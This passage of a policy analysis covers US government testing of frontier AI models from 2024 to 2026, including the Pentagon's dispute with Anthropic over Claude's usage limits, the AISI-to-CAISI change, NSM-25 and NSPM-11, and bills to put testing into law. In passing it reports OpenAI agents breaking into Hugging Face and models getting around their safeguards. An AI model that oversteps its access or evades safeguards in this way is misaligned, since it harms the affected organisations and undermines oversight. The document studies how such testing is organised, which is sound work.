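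One argument for the supplier is that it knows how its model behaves. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Claude's behavior, including its failure modes, and engineers are expected to refuse to certify a part for a use it wasn't built for. Companies are also generally free to choose their customers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so a refusal would have delayed the Pentagon without preventing it from acting. If companies that refuse are excluded from every contractor's Pentagon work, few will refuse, and officials will hear fewer warnings about what the companies' models can't do.

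A supplier's judgement can be wrong or self-interested, and if four developers each applied their own principles, the country's defence policy would be incoherent. The surveillance limit is the harder one to justify on technical grounds. Congress could write a better version that binds every vendor.

The Pentagon should be able to insist on its terms and buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses them, and even Judge Lin agreed. It is also defensible to exclude Claude from weapons that might fail if the model refused an instruction. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business went far beyond what those aims required. How much of the rest survives now depends on whether "manipulate" covers a restriction that the supplier disclosed.

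### Terms to settle first

Most of this dispute was over terms that neither side had defined before the Pentagon came to depend on Claude. Before a model reaches a classified network, the agency and the developer should agree on the following.

1. **What the limits mean.** "Mass surveillance" needs examples, such as whether it covers combining purchased location data on a million Americans. "Autonomous" needs them too. An officer who approves 80 targets an hour is technically in control, but has 45 seconds for each.
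2. **Which law counts.** The contract should fix whether "lawful" means the law on the day of signing or the day of use, and who decides when the two sides disagree.
3. **What the model will refuse.** The developer should list every subject on which it has trained refusals, update the list with each version, and let the agency test it before accepting the model. This would answer most of Katsas's worry about hidden restrictions.
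4. **Who checks.** Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. A cleared third party, such as an inspector general, could review a sample of the logs and tell the developer only whether the customer had kept to the terms.
5. **How exceptions work.** The parties should agree on emergencies in advance. Nobody should have to telephone a company during an operation.
6. **How to part.** The agency needs a transition period long enough to move its work, and the developer needs assurance that refusing new terms will cost it the contract and nothing more.
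7. **Safety testing.** Access for testers belongs in a separate agreement with its own end date, so that a quarrel over military use can't stop the government from learning what the model could do in the wrong hands.

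## What the change of administration altered and what it left in place

A separate agreement can protect safety testing from a dispute with one supplier, but not from a change of administration. When Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, NNSA had been red-teaming Claude for seven months, AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were ten weeks old, and NSM-25 was twelve days old. Congress had passed no law requiring any of this work, so the next president could end it without congressional approval.

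### Doubts after the election

Axios reported in mid-November that it was unclear whether the testing partnerships would survive. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order on AI, and his adviser Elon Musk was hard to predict. Musk had helped found OpenAI out of concern that AI could endanger humanity, and he had backed a failed California bill on safety controls. He was also promoting his own company, xAI, whose model had few limits on what it would say. (xAI signed a testing agreement with the government 18 months later.)

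NNSA's pilot was the easiest part for a hostile administration to end, because it was due to stop in February 2025 anyway. NNSA carried on with the tests, which suggests that someone in the Energy Department wanted them.

### From the revocation to the renaming

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This ended the requirement for developers to report on their training runs and red-teaming, but left in place the TRAINS Taskforce, the two access agreements and NSM-25, which Biden had issued as a separate directive.

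Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order somewhat too broadly, as telling officials to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI.

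NSM-25 fell within that review because the White House had written it to carry out section 4.8 of the revoked order. Trump's advisers therefore had instructions from January 2025 to examine it, yet it stayed in force for another 16 months. They may have approved of it, or they may not have got round to reviewing it.

AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. Vice President Vance's delegation to the Paris AI summit that month included no AISI staff, according to Reuters. News outlets then reported that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 people, mostly probationary employees, who have been in their jobs too briefly to have full protection against dismissal. Most AISI staff were probationary because the institute was little more than a year old. The cuts NIST actually made were apparently much smaller.

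In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. The agreement no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills NIST wanted from them, and it gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

The center was also short of money. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut NIST by $325 million. Roll Call reported that Congress still appropriated up to $10 million for the center that year, but that is little compared with the billions that developers spend. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told ABC 17 News in 2026 that the center had fewer technical staff and less computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

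### What the renaming changed

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI. The announcement's list of duties suggested a much smaller change than his remarks, which sounded like the end of the institute's work. He said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for national security risks, and work with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The named risks were cyber attacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, which were among the risks NSM-25 had assigned to AISI. CAISI's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad.

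Lutnick's list dropped civil rights, which NSM-25 had directed AISI to cover where appropriate, and how far a model can act on its own. CAISI could still study autonomy, since the listed risks were only examples, but with $10 million it would spend first on the risks he had named. In hindsight, omitting autonomy looks like the more serious omission, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face thirteen months later.

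The AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, kept most of NSM-25's arrangement for testing. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers and with agencies expert in nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats. CAISI would also study Chinese models, look for back doors in foreign systems used in critical infrastructure, and help recruit leading researchers into government. Klare summarises the plan's general approach as hands-off, which is a fair description of its approach to commercial regulation but not to testing.

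The plan differed from NSM-25 mainly in form. It recommended actions but set no deadlines for them. It also left the deadlines in NSM-25 in place, so agencies had two overlapping sets of instructions, one of them from the previous administration.

### What agencies did while NSM-25 was in force

NSM-25 lasted 589 days, 501 of them under Trump. Some of the work it called for was done. AISI tested o1 before its release in December 2024 and published a second draft of its guidance on misuse five days before the inauguration. Anthropic has described AISI's work on the filters for Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, so testing was still going on soon after the institute lost its director. NNSA finished its year of red-teaming and wrote its list of nuclear warning signs.

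Less is public about the NSA. A Small Wars Journal article mentions an arrangement in which cleared Anthropic specialists work inside the agency to help evaluate and strengthen commercial models. This resembles the rapid classified testing that NSM-25 called for, but the article doesn't date the arrangement or name any models.

The agencies were supposed to send their reports to the president through his national security adviser. Trump removed his first adviser, Mike Waltz, on 1 May 2025 and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state. The roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests was due on 22 May. The next day the White House made deep cuts to the National Security Council's staff, who would have read it. The first annual reports on testing were due on 21 July, two days before Trump released his own AI plan.

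Little of what agencies did can easily be credited to NSM-25. NNSA's tests and the access agreements predated the memorandum, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models followed from the Action Plan. Least is known about the tasks that existed only because of NSM-25, such as the roadmap and the annual reports.

| Commitment of 2024 | State in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Changed | NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the Action Plan |
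| AISI's tests before release | Continued under CAISI | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models |
| NNSA's nuclear testing | Continued in 2025, unknown since March 2026 | Anthropic called the evaluations ongoing in August 2025; NNSA told its teams in March 2026 to pause work that used Anthropic's models |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Continued | CAISI still convened it in May 2026 |
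| NSA's classified cyber tests | Changed | The June 2026 order gave the NSA a larger role just before NSM-25 lapsed |
| Roadmap and pilot for classified chemical and biological tests | Unknown; the duty has ended | NSM-25 did not require publication, and NSPM-11 has no such task |
| Annual reports to the president | Unknown; the duty has ended | The reports were internal, and NSPM-11 does not ask for them |
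| Sharing of test results with AISI within 30 days | The duty has ended | NSPM-11 has no equivalent, though agencies still give feedback through the taskforce |

"Unknown" in the table covers the whole range from a finished product in a safe to a task that nobody started.

### NSM-25 and NSPM-11 compared

When Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* said the old memorandum was a source of "ideological mandates" that slowed adoption and had led to a dangerous dependence on single vendors.

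The first complaint has some basis, given the civil rights testing and the framework of prohibited uses. The second is weak, because NSM-25 directed officials to improve purchasing so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems", and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, after Trump took office. Neither complaint concerns the classified tests. The administration has not publicly argued that testing models for nuclear or biological danger was a mistake, although its memorandum removed the written requirement to do so.

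| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of testing | Find out whether a model could help an attacker, and separately whether it suits government use | Make sure a model works reliably and securely for the government |
| Nuclear and radiological risk | Energy Department tests a model within 30 days of receiving it | No testing duty |
| Chemical and biological risk | Roadmap and pilot for classified tests | No testing duty |
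| Cyber risk | Classified NSA tests of what models can do in attacks | Joint red-teaming with willing companies, mainly to protect their technology |
| Test methods | AISI guidance and benchmarks, meant largely for developers | Standard methods from the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Facilities | Infrastructure for nuclear tests, including tests with Restricted Data | A plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides money |
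| Regular reports | Yearly findings for the president | No yearly report on test findings |
| Commerce Department | AISI is the companies' main contact | No task |

The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for "Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation" by 3 October 2026. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does the job it was bought for. The White House also wanted methods for "conformity verification" and "sustainment" of high-security systems, which presumably means confirming that each installed copy matches the approved one and testing it again as it changes.

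Common testing methods would be an improvement. Under NSM-25, each agency buying a model decided how much testing was enough, and two agencies could test the same model in ways that nobody could compare. With a shared method, the second agency could accept the first one's results and test only what is specific to its own work. The main risk is that the agencies writing the methods also use the models, so they might choose tests that most products pass. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods, which become public only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never be able to judge how hard the tests are.

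NSPM-11 called for a roadmap on access to computing by 3 September 2026 that would include an AI test range "for national security use cases", but it did not create the range. The memorandum allows 90 days for the roadmap, though Small Wars Journal lists it among the 120-day tasks. The range resembles the virtual proving ground for AI that the Action Plan had proposed for the Pentagon a year earlier.

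Testers could use such a range to test models for dangers as well as for suitability, since both need secure rooms, chips and cleared staff. NNSA would be an obvious user, since it complained in 2025 that it lacked infrastructure for testing. The Energy Secretary helps write the roadmap but the Commerce Secretary does not, so CAISI's testers could have to ask for time on a facility designed around others' needs.

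Two former officials reach different conclusions about the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it moves testing from a civilian standards body to the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change".

Horowitz is more accurate about suitability testing. NSM-25 had already left that to the agencies that wanted to use a model, and both presidents made commanders and agency heads responsible for the results. Nguyen's description fits cyber testing better, though the change there came mostly from the June order, three days before NSPM-11. Neither writer discusses what happened to nuclear, chemical and biological testing. The public directives of June 2026 assign no one to do this testing, and it depends on CAISI's agreements,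 the Action Plan and whatever NNSA considers its own job.

The classified annexes might change this account. NSM-25 had one, and the White House promised another for NSPM-11 by 3 September 2026. The new annex could assign the missing tests to someone, in which case the developers would need to know, because they would have to supply the models.

### Why most of the testing survived

After the change of administration, compulsory reporting by developers and the civil rights tests ended, and public reports on American models had also ended by mid-2026. Voluntary testing before release and the taskforce continued, and the nuclear work continued until at least early 2026.

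CAISI's low cost is the simplest explanation for its survival, but it probably better explains why the center stayed small. An office with $10 million a year is hardly worth the trouble of closing, yet the administration closed or cut many cheap programmes in 2025, and it gave CAISI new duties when it could have let the office decline.

Developers had their own reasons to want government testing. They get free testing from people with knowledge they can't hire, a single office to talk to, and something to point to when a customer or a state legislature asks about safety. Their self-interest explains well which parts were lost, since companies had no reason to miss the compulsory reports. It explains less well why Google and xAI had no announced agreement in 2025 and showed visible interest only in May 2026. Companies also resisted when the government asked for more. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence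 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials tried to cut the access period in the draft order from 90 days to 14.

Standing legal missions, which don't depend on who is president, are a good explanation for why NNSA and the NSA kept their names and duties in 2025. They don't explain everything that survived, because AISI had no statute behind it and continued anyway, though the administration gave it a new name and a new list of duties. The chemical and biological tests, which no single agency owned, left the least trace. NNSA's legal mission gave its work less protection in March 2026, when the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models because of a dispute at the Pentagon.

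Fear of China explains what CAISI published, since its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi let the administration compare Chinese models unfavourably with American ones, but it can't explain why NNSA spent a year asking Claude about nuclear weapons. Officials also use this fear to argue against slowing American developers. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC in September 2026 that he did not think a pause was a good strategy, because other countries were still developing the technology (KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026)).

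The programme most likely continued through 2025 because the expert agencies wanted it to, the developers were willing, and nobody senior cared enough to stop them. Those reasons don't explain its growth in 2026. Klare attributes the administration's change of mind to models that got around their safeguards, the dispute with Anthropic, and Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials. The timing supports him, since the new agreements and the June order all came within two months of Mythos. A programme that depends on alarm may shrink again when the alarm passes, which is one reason to put it into law.

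### Attempts to put the center into law

Congress first tried to give AISI a legal basis in 2024, when committees in both chambers approved bills to do so, but none became law before Trump took office.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. Roll Call reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needs. He also proposed and then withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

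An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year. The center could therefore become permanent in law while its funding stays at $10 million.

The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though the next Congress could put CAISI into law through other bills. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan were drafting a wider AI bill that would also have done so. Trahan is now rewriting their FRONTIER Act, and it is uncertain whether the new version will cover the center. Lau and colleagues also describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties, who plan to help write AI bills.

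Under the American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the rules for compulsory reviews and the NSA would carry them out. The June order did not separate those two roles. The act would also give Commerce a reason to keep people who understand the tests, even if Congress never mentions CAISI by name.

With a statute, a president could not abolish the center by memorandum, developers could sign longer agreements with it, and staff would have less reason to leave before an election. A statute wouldn't protect the quality of the center's work, however. CISA has had its own statute since 2018, and lawmakers were still arguing in November 2026 over whether it had enough people. A law can also make a bad arrangement hard to change. If Congress wrote today's list of risks into the law, adding a new one might take years, so the bill should let the center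 decide what to test and require it to report what it has tested.

### Who leads in late 2026

Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, and several signed an accord promising internal and external reviews of their work. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). It might improve how companies check themselves, but it can't replace classified testing, because outside auditors without clearances can't do that testing.

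On 4 October Trump named Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. He succeeds the investor David Sacks as the administration's informal "AI czar". The force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led its side of the dispute with Anthropic.

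The Force's job is mostly coordination and outreach. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure providers among the groups it will contact. Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump named nobody from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, or the Energy Department, which runs NNSA.

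The Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will work with Clayton against foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse or compromise American AI. It is a law enforcement unit with no announced role in testing.

In practice the NSA probably has the most influence over unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to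 a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei names no source and no model, so his claims need caution. But the government's statement of 2 December confirms that developers had disclosed such discoveries and that the NSA had assessed them, which makes his other claims more believable. If he is right, the voluntary programme has become considerably stricter than the June order, and neither Congress nor the public has seen the rules. His claim that no other federal agency could red-team the top models is too strong, at least for nuclear weapons, where the NSA would need the NNSA's help.

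CAISI's position has weakened, but it still holds the agreements, and companies brought the encryption findings to it as well as to the NSA. BGR notes that between the May draft of the order and the signed version, the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the drafters had to consult, so somebody argued for keeping the department involved. A developer with a new model in December 2026 may therefore deal with CAISI for general testing, the NSA for cyber, NNSA for nuclear questions and Clayton's Force for policy. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, but the NSA also belongs to the Pentagon, so he does not fully control the most important tester.

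### How a lapse shows

A new administration seldom announces that it has stopped testing, because it is much easier to leave a post empty, let a pilot run out or stop asking for a report. An auditor should check whether the people meant to receive required work are still in place. The White House, for example, cut the staff who would have read the NSM-25 reports. The same could happen with the review of the new test methods, because the National Cyber Director, who was due to carry it out, lost his post in November 2026.

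Renaming an office causes a milder version of the problem. Old web pages disappear, staff change titles, and officials can truthfully answer that no office of that name has such a duty. Anyone checking can avoid this by asking about the task instead of the office: who last tested a model for biological risk on a classified system, when they did it, and who would do it next.

Officials preparing for the January 2029 transition can protect a programme in several ways, and the record since 2024 gives some idea of how well they work. Agreements with companies lasted, but the new administration could rewrite them. A presidential memorandum remained formally in force for 501 days under a president who disliked it, with little sign that anyone enforced it. Work inside an agency with its own legal mission fared best in 2025. Protecting a programme by statute has not yet been tried.

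NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without saying which duties should pass to someone else. The easiest precaution is a handover list that gives, for each duty, its owner, its legal basis, the date someone last carried it out and the official who receives the result. With such a list, the White House would have had to decide openly whether to keep the chemical and biological tests.
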